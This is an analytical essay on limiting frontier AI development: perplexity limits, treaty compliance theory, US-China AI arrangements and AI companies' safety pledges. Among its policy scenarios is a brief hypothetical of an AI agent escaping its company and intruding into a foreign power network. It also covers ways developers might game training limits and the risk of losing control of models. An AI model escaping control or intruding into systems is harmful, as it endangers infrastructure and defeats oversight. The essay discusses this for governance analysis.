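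The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 130 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another's divides it into 200 and scores 0.52. Both total 104 and predict the passage equally well, but the second model's lower score per token makes it seem far more advanced. Measuring per byte instead of per token removes this distortion. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test data, and the two companies' scores are directly comparable because they divide text in the same way.

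It would be harder to stop developers from manipulating the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had changed its training objective to evade the limit or for good technical reasons.

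Omitting post-training is even more serious. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

Whether this could happen again depends on the sign of s in the earlier example. If further post-training needs better pre-trained models, a perplexity limit will slow both pre-training and post-training. Larsen and colleagues are unsure, but they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's models into AI researchers that are better than any human and could then find ways to build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

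Developers could also keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them. If six months of such research doubled what each chip could achieve, a company could use the whole gain in its first training run after the limit ended. An outsider could get the methods sooner through spying or a leak. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party oversees it. They argue that the stored-up progress makes the limit harmful only if the burst of progress afterward does more damage than the extra time prevents, and that the parties could lift the limit gradually.

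### Revising the limits

Pachocki's plan for successive limits responds to part of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues hope that developers would amend the standard whenever someone found a way around it. The naval powers did this with some success. The Washington treaty had not counted aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan was building one, the *Ryūjō*, when the London treaty began counting them.

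But that revision took eight years and a failed conference. If algorithms improve fourfold every year, a compute limit left unchanged for eight years would end up permitting the equivalent of a training run about 65,000 times as large. The parties could agree in advance to tighten the limit on a schedule, to avoid negotiating each change. However, they would have to guess the rate of progress, and if progress were slower than they expected, the limit would soon be much stricter than they had intended.

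The parties could also limit several things at once. Politics aside, elifland and romeo would prefer to combine a cap on research computing with a lag or freeze on internal use, because the cap works immediately and the lag or freeze has longer-term benefits. But each added measure is something else to bargain over, and each party will want the strictest limits where its rivals are strongest. Inspectors also have another number to check. If each of four tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant developer, the developer has a 19% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

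A very broad limit can be simpler to check than a set of narrow ones. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models. Inspectors would then not need to distinguish pre-training from post-training, or safety research from capabilities research. But the companies would have to give up almost all the research they hope to profit from, including safety research that needs its own computing power.

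## Compliance with an agreement and its effect

Compliance means that the parties' conduct matches the text of the agreement. Effect is the difference the agreement makes to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. The easiest limit for parties to keep is one that requires no change in their conduct. If every driver on a road already travels at between 50 and 70 kilometres an hour, they will all obey a speed limit of 100 without driving any differently.

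An agreement can also have a large effect despite poor compliance. Suppose ten drivers would all travel at 70 if there were no speed limit. When a limit of 50 is set, four drivers obey it and six slow down to 60, hoping that the police will ignore them. Only 40% of the drivers comply, but the average speed falls from 70 to 56.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that the members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Some agreements do little to change even the parties' own conduct. The World Health Organization has a code of practice for countries that recruit health workers from abroad. Four years after the code's adoption, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* questioned people familiar with recruitment in four rich countries, and most reported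 no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code.

The effect of an agreement is also easy to confuse with the effect of the policies it recommends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* separates the two for smoking. Many tobacco policies work where governments carry them out, but that does not show that governments needed a treaty to adopt them.

### Why states break treaties

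Chayes and Chayes, two American legal scholars, assume that states generally keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is plausible because officials have too little time to keep reassessing whether each treaty still serves their state's interests, so they follow the rule. States also help to write the treaties they join, usually over several years, and most governments feel some obligation to obey the law.

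If this is right, deliberate cheating is rare and most breaches have other causes, such as ambiguous rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration set no quota on Japanese steel. Instead, Japanese steelmakers limited their sales to the United States, nominally by choice but probably because they expected a quota if they refused. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke GATT rules.

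Another cause is lack of capacity. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to control what power stations and drivers do. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Finally, some treaties require changes to a whole economy, so a country on its way to complying may look like a violator for years.

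Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules, technical help, money and discussion to sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective. They also think a treaty can survive some violations, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The United States complained for years but never seriously tried to leave the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar.

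This case is weaker evidence against enforcement than it seems, because the United States also made a solution a condition for progress on future arms agreements, which was a penalty even though nobody called it a sanction.

### Easy pieces and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need to rehearse. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestra may have switched to easier music.

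States also choose their own obligations, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate. Most treaties therefore require only modest changes in behavior, and high compliance may show only that the treaties are shallow.

An example with invented numbers shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries, both with a discount factor of 0.4, each cut a tariff by x units. Each gains 10x from the other's cut and loses x² from its own. A country that breaks the deal saves x² immediately. The other country then raises its own tariff again for a number of periods, which costs the violator 10x − x² in each. Both countries keep the deal if

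(10x − x²) × (0.4 + 0.4² + …) ≥ x²

with one term in the second bracket for each period of punishment.

| Cut by each country | Gain to each if both comply | Extra gain from cheating | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 period |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 period |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 2 periods |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | Permanent |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | No length is enough |

As the cut rises from 1 to 4, the gain from the agreement less than triples, while the gain from cheating grows sixteenfold. Someone who studied only treaties with cuts of 1 or 2 would find that a mild threat was always enough. Downs and colleagues get a similar result from a more detailed model in which both countries start with tariffs of 100%. Sustaining a 5% reduction takes two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

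Downs and colleagues find many shallow agreements among real treaties. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty (SALT II) let each superpower increase its number of nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. States around the Mediterranean agreed on a plan against pollution only after removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues even count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing research that found most of the emissions cuts came before its ratification.

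As trade rules have become deeper, enforcement has become stronger. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, authorises retaliation unless the members unanimously reject it.

### Oil at sea

Both sides of the debate cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships no longer had to discharge it from their oil tanks. The new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but compliance was almost perfect.

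Supporters of Chayes and Chayes's approach attribute this to openness, because an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks but not what it discharged at sea. Downs and colleagues point to the penalty. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The treaty changed both at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. But the case is evidence against relying on help and discussion alone, since the tanker owners who ignored the old limits could have obeyed them.

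The START arms control treaty is a harder case for Downs and colleagues because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their strategic warheads by about 40%, with no formal penalty for breaking it. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its arsenal might have shrunk anyway. That may be true, but if they can explain every deep treaty without penalties by some change in circumstances, their theory becomes very hard to disprove. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

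Companies could break an AI agreement because its rules are unclear or because they gain by cheating. A company that is unsure whether a training run counts as capabilities research needs a clearer rule. Technical help would not stop a company that secretly doubles its training budget to win customers, because it already understands the rule.

### Who signs

States choose both how much a treaty requires and whether to join it. Those that join therefore differed from those that don't before the treaty existed, so simply comparing the two groups can be misleading about the treaty's effect.

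Suppose ten countries consider a treaty to cut a pollutant by 20%. Six had already planned to make that cut, so they join. The other four had planned no cut, and they stay out. Members' emissions fall by 20% and outsiders' emissions don't fall, but the treaty has had no effect. If it also persuades a seventh country to join and make the cut, its average effect across the seven members is about 3 percentage points, but simply comparing members with outsiders would still give 20 points.

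Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some governments joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to comply. If the governments with the worst records are the most eager to improve their reputations by signing, members may behave worse than outsiders even if the treaty improves their behavior somewhat.

Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what parties would have done without a treaty from their conduct when they signed it or from the trend before then. Both estimates are crude. An analyst who extended the trend from the early 1980s would have predicted ever larger Soviet arsenals, and so would have given START credit for reductions that resulted in large part from the Soviet collapse.

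### A better deal is worth fighting over

Deeper agreements may need stronger enforcement, but Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that adding it can make an agreement harder to reach. Before states can enforce a deal, they have to choose one of the many that would leave them all better off. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more they gain from better terms, and the longer they may be willing to hold out for them.

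Suppose a country can accept a deal worth 4 a year, or refuse it for a year, hoping its rival will offer one worth 6. By refusing, the country loses 4 now and gains 2 in each remaining year if the rival gives in. If the deal would expire after five years, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to give in. If it would last 21 years, a chance above 10% is enough. Since the rival can make the same calculation, both may hold out for years while paying for an arms race that neither wants.

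Fearon thinks this helps to explain the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not keep up with American military production forever. He regarded this advantage as bargaining power that the United States should not give up for little in return. If the arms race had been only a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two governments that expected to face each other for decades would have had good reason to cooperate.

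Fearon's evidence is only suggestive, because he had no good measure of how much governments valued the future. He compares border disputes and civil wars with short-term deals such as joint action in currency markets. Settlements of the former should last, and stalemates are often long, while governments usually reach the short-term deals quickly. But these cases also differ in many other ways. In talks among several states, a country may also decide not to hold out because it fears that the others will make a deal without it. The United States and China have less reason to fear this, because no other party can replace either of them.

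The two countries would therefore have reason to bargain for a long time over an AI treaty that fixed their relative power for decades, particularly if each thought that delay favored it. They would argue less over a deal that either could leave next year, but that deal would also restrain them less.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) covers every field of treaty-making. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the impact of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies (a meta-analysis).

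| Policy area | Overall finding |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Treaties consistently produced their intended effects |
| Environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime affairs, security | Treaties mostly failed to produce their intended effects |

Enforcement was the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on the study, reports that the study also found that successful treaties worked through social pressure and shared norms rather than long-term legal processes alone. In the earlier debate, then, Downs and colleagues were right to stress enforcement, but Chayes and Chayes were also right that much of a treaty's influence doesn't come from courts and penalties.

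The study has several weaknesses as a guide to new agreements. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers can measure the impact of only a small and unrepresentative share of them. Trade is unusually easy to study because customs offices record it. A security treaty may succeed by preventing a war, in which case researchers have no event to count. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there was none. If a treaty reduces a harm by 3% and a study's margin of error is 10%, the study will probably miss the effect.

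A meta-analysis can't remove selection bias that the original studies didn't correct. Countries that sign a trade agreement usually want to trade with each other already, which may explain some of its success. Selection bias also affects the result on enforcement, because governments that intend to comply have less to fear from penalties and may accept them more readily. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman rightly say only that enforcement could make other treaties more effective.

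The word "enforcement" can also cover many different measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for a systematic review of this kind, includes legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". Evidence that enforcement helps therefore does not necessarily show that trade sanctions help.

These are reasons to doubt that the average treaty is as useless as the study's title suggests, but they aren't evidence that treaties without enforcement work. Someone who proposes an AI treaty without penalties should be able to explain why it would do better than most of the treaties in the sample.

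### Agreements nobody gains by breaking

Some agreements need no penalties to secure compliance. Fearon gives the example of air traffic rules, which largely enforce themselves. A pilot who ignores the common rules is more likely to crash, so each country wants to follow whatever rules the others follow. International radio conventions and product standards work in much the same way.

Suppose two countries must choose a format for sending each other urgent warnings. If both use the first format, one gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 4. If both use the second, they swap payoffs. If they use different formats, neither can read the other's messages and both get 0. They may argue about which format to adopt, but once they have agreed, even the country with the worse deal would lose 4 by switching alone.

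Downs and colleagues' criticism of high compliance concerns treaties that restrict something the parties want to do, such as pollute or build weapons. It doesn't apply to agreements such as those on air traffic rules, which can prevent many deaths even if no country sacrifices anything to keep them.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a "hot line" in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither had anything to gain by cutting the line, since each wanted to be able to explain itself before the other launched its missiles. But an agreement to maintain a line doesn't oblige anyone to use it or to tell the truth over it.

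Incident reports are only partly a matter of coordination. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. If the American government admits what happened, it loses 2 from embarrassment. If it keeps quiet, there is some chance that China will mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and the United States would then lose 50. The government should therefore report the escape if it thinks that chance is above 4%. China would not mistake an accident that stays inside an American laboratory for an attack, so the government has little reason to report one, even though China might learn something useful about safety.

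A duty to report such accidents would therefore need more than a telephone line. States already neglect many reporting duties that are much less burdensome. Chayes and Chayes call states' reporting record generally disappointing and blame this mostly on weak bureaucracies and the low priority given to reporting.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced two arrangements with China on AI. In November, after Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding about military decisions.

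| Arrangement | Source | Content | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | Exchanges of views on risks and benefits, with the next by November | Whether the talks should lead to any limits |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | A line of communication between the two countries for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
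| Human control of military decisions | Bessent's remarks to CNBC, November | Human involvement in military decisions and no autonomous AI for major military actions | What counts as involvement or as a major action |

The September terms appear in a fact sheet, which is one government's account of the deal and not a treaty. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to qualify and what the two governments would tell each other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported. That proposal could be a starting point for defining an incident, but the fact sheet doesn't contain a definition.

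The November understanding is much less certain. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Indian news site Rediff (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also quoted a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's quoted remarks are compatible with Bessent's version but don't mention military decisions.

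None of these reported terms limits how capable an AI system may become, how much computing power a developer may use or when it may release a model. They provide for no inspections or penalties. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The absence of limits is deliberate, at least on the American side. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

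### Keeping a human involved

If neither government ever planned to let AI start a major attack by itself, both will keep the November understanding and it will change nothing. But the temptation to let AI act alone may be real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. If the faster side wins, each side would gain by letting its machines act alone while the other waited for an officer's approval, so a promise to keep humans involved is not a matter of coordination.

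A government could also easily keep the promise in form only. It could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike, even if no officer had time to question any of them. An officer who must approve 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each. Liao worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in a war would come to rely on the machine's advice. Checking whether officers really question the recommendations would be very difficult, since neither side will let the other observe how its commanders make decisions.

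### What shallow agreements can still do

The incident channel is the most promising of the three arrangements because both governments benefit from avoiding an accidental war. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one of them dangerously misreads an AI incident, and that a working channel halves that chance. Over ten years, the risk of at least one such misreading falls from about 18% to 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an agreement could be valuable without slowing AI development.

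Shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones. In 1979 a group of mostly European and North American states signed a convention on cross-border air pollution that began as little more than a promise to cooperate. In 1985 they added a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and in 1988 they added another on nitrogen oxides. Chayes and Chayes think starting with modest duties lets states gain experience and sometimes discover interests they didn't know they had. Fearon adds that regular negotiations create precedents, which can make later disputes over terms easier to settle.

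It isn't clear how much the first agreement contributes to the later ones. The states that signed the air pollution convention may already have been moving towards limits, which is the selection problem again. The Mediterranean plan also started with weak duties, and Downs and colleagues call it an embarrassing failure. They would expect the United States and China to need stronger enforcement as soon as they moved from exchanging views to giving up something valuable.

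Even a vague promise can make the consequences of some conduct worse. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a large missile defence without the ABM Treaty, the United States would have responded with a defence of its own or some other military move, whereas building one in violation of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries. The November understanding could have a weaker effect of this kind, but only if both governments acknowledge it. Only an American official has described it, so a Chinese commander who acted against it could hardly be accused of breaking a promise.

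The two governments could put that promise in writing, define an incident and agree how quickly each must report one. They could also use the dialogue to work through examples, which Liao says are still lacking, of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. These steps would let them find out whether they want the arrangements to work without either giving up any capability.

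## Voluntary promises by AI companies

AI companies have made many of the promises that restrain AI development without any law or treaty requiring them. As with treaties, the main question is whether signing changes what the signatories do. The AI companies' promises are too recent to settle this, but the chemical industry has a much longer record with a similar programme, which it has run since 1989.

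### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for its competitors' accidents. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output in the United States, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

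Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialised staff but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but using less paper in its offices could be enough. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

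King and Lenox had unusually good data because American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

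Suppose a plant emits 120 units in a year when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 110, while similar plants emit 80. The plant has become cleaner, but the gap between it and similar plants has grown from 20 units to 30. On this relative measure, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership made a careless company look much like its careful competitors, so outsiders had less reason to put pressure on it.

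The evidence that the programme made its members worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is stronger, since none of the tests showed faster improvement.

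Responsible Care may still have helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after the programme began. Non-members accounted for that acceleration, while members improved no faster than before. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect.

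They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the political scientist Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and it had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### What audits added

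By 2002, Responsible Care's defenders could reply that the programme King and Lenox had studied no longer existed. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quoted them as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used this change to test whether audits affected emissions. It compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities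 and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one.

Auditors can confirm that a company follows its procedures, but if those procedures don't commit it to a particular result, it can pass the audit without polluting less. The industry's own report, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), cites third-party audits of nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. But a fall among members alone doesn't show what they would have emitted without the programme.

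### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to let independent experts test their systems before release, to protect their models from theft and to publish their models' capabilities and limits. The administration was also preparing an executive order and meant to seek legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial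 Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced, and Apple joined in 2024.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies. It broke each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

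A zero on this rubric means that a company published no relevant evidence, not that it had no security. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since thieves could use the information. But without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept one of their most important promises.

The commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including China's Zhipu, and the number later grew to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

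In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk was acceptable or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause. Without such thresholds, nobody can show that a company has broken the central promise made at the Seoul summit.

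Both studies graded what companies wrote, and a company can act better or worse than its documents. Some later rules are not public. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a voluntary framework for testing new models, but the administration did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". The government may have had security reasons for withholding the framework, but outsiders cannot judge whether a company has complied with rules they haven't seen.

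### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment lapses or weakens if a rival does not do the same. OpenAI added one to its safety framework in April 2025, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrased the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The framework is stricter than that paraphrase, because OpenAI must meet four conditions before it can use the provision.

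| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival's release has changed the danger | Acting on rumours | OpenAI judges the evidence itself |
| The change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm | Giving up safeguards that still protect people | Small increases by several companies add up |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Quiet weakening | The announcement may encourage other companies to follow |
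| OpenAI's safeguards remain stricter than the rival's | A race to the weakest safeguards | A very careless rival sets a very low standard |

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal who is refused help with an attack by a protected model may just get it from an unprotected one. But if OpenAI loses control of its own model, the harm adds to any harm a rival's model causes, so the rival's carelessness is no reason for OpenAI to take more risk of accidents.

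Even for misuse, small changes can add up. Suppose a rival's release raises the expected harm to 100, and four other companies then each relax their safeguards enough to add 5. Each can argue that its own contribution is small, but together they raise the total to 120.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in 2023, it promised to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place, regardless of what its competitors did. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

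This condition limits how many companies would have to pause and for how long. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one of them would have to pause. Suppose this company is five months ahead and regards three months as significant. If its rivals keep going at full speed, its obligation to pause ends after two months, even if its safeguards aren't ready.

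Critics think a promise is worthless if it depends on every rival doing the same. In June 2026 the blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional pledge to slow down "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The blog returned to this objection in *Same Song, New Ticker*, after Anthropic delayed its next model. Outsiders can more easily hold a company to an unconditional promise, but the company may drop it when keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did.

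### When a condition protects cooperation

A developer's promise to pace only as long as its rival does works much like the grim trigger strategy in game theory. If the developer notices a defection soon enough, the condition protects it and deters the rival from racing.

However, the condition can deter only a rival that would lose from the response. A company that publishes an open-weight model to attract users may not care whether OpenAI weakens its safeguards, and may even welcome it. The same holds for outsiders that never agreed to anything. In these cases the condition spreads the defection and could not have prevented it.

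In the first section's example of five developers, each system has a 10% chance of causing an accident without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. Suppose one developer never uses safeguards, a second will abandon its own if one rival has none, a third if two have none, and so on. Each decision then triggers the next until all five systems are unprotected, and the chance of at least one accident rises from about 14% to 41%. If the second developer would instead abandon its safeguards only after two rivals had none, nobody would follow the first, and the chance would stay at about 14%.

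A condition is therefore safer if it takes more than one careless rival to trigger it, and if the company must restore its safeguards when the rivals restore theirs. It also matters who decides that a rival has defected. A company judging for itself under commercial pressure will probably mistake a careful rival for a careless one more often than an independent body would.

### The White House Accord

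President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments.

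The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control. The right-hand column draws partly on an analysis in the National Law Review.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | How much risk is acceptable |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How quickly |
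| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they test and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | What it must do if an auditor finds a serious danger |

Like the codes of Responsible Care, the accord requires procedures but not results. A company could set up all four layers, pass every audit and still build a more dangerous model each month. But the accord goes beyond the first version of Responsible Care by asking for outside auditors from the start and making directors responsible for acting on what the auditors find.

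The signatories cautiously state that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, says any government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to believe something. He notes that the companies used the firmer "will" only for their plan to meet regularly and set standards.

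But the accord also contains a sentence that is closer to a promise. Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as calling the controls and audits critical and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that never hired an auditor could therefore hardly claim to have kept its word, but the main problem is that a company could hire a lenient one.

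Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, and no government agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, still considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. According to the National Law Review's analysis, a flexible duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes so fast.

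The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If they expect this, they have some reason to take the accord seriously now, since a good record might win them milder rules, but they also have a reason to keep it vague.

### What the signatories have done since

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate government policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group is to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around early February 2027.

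On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report based on a White House statement, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

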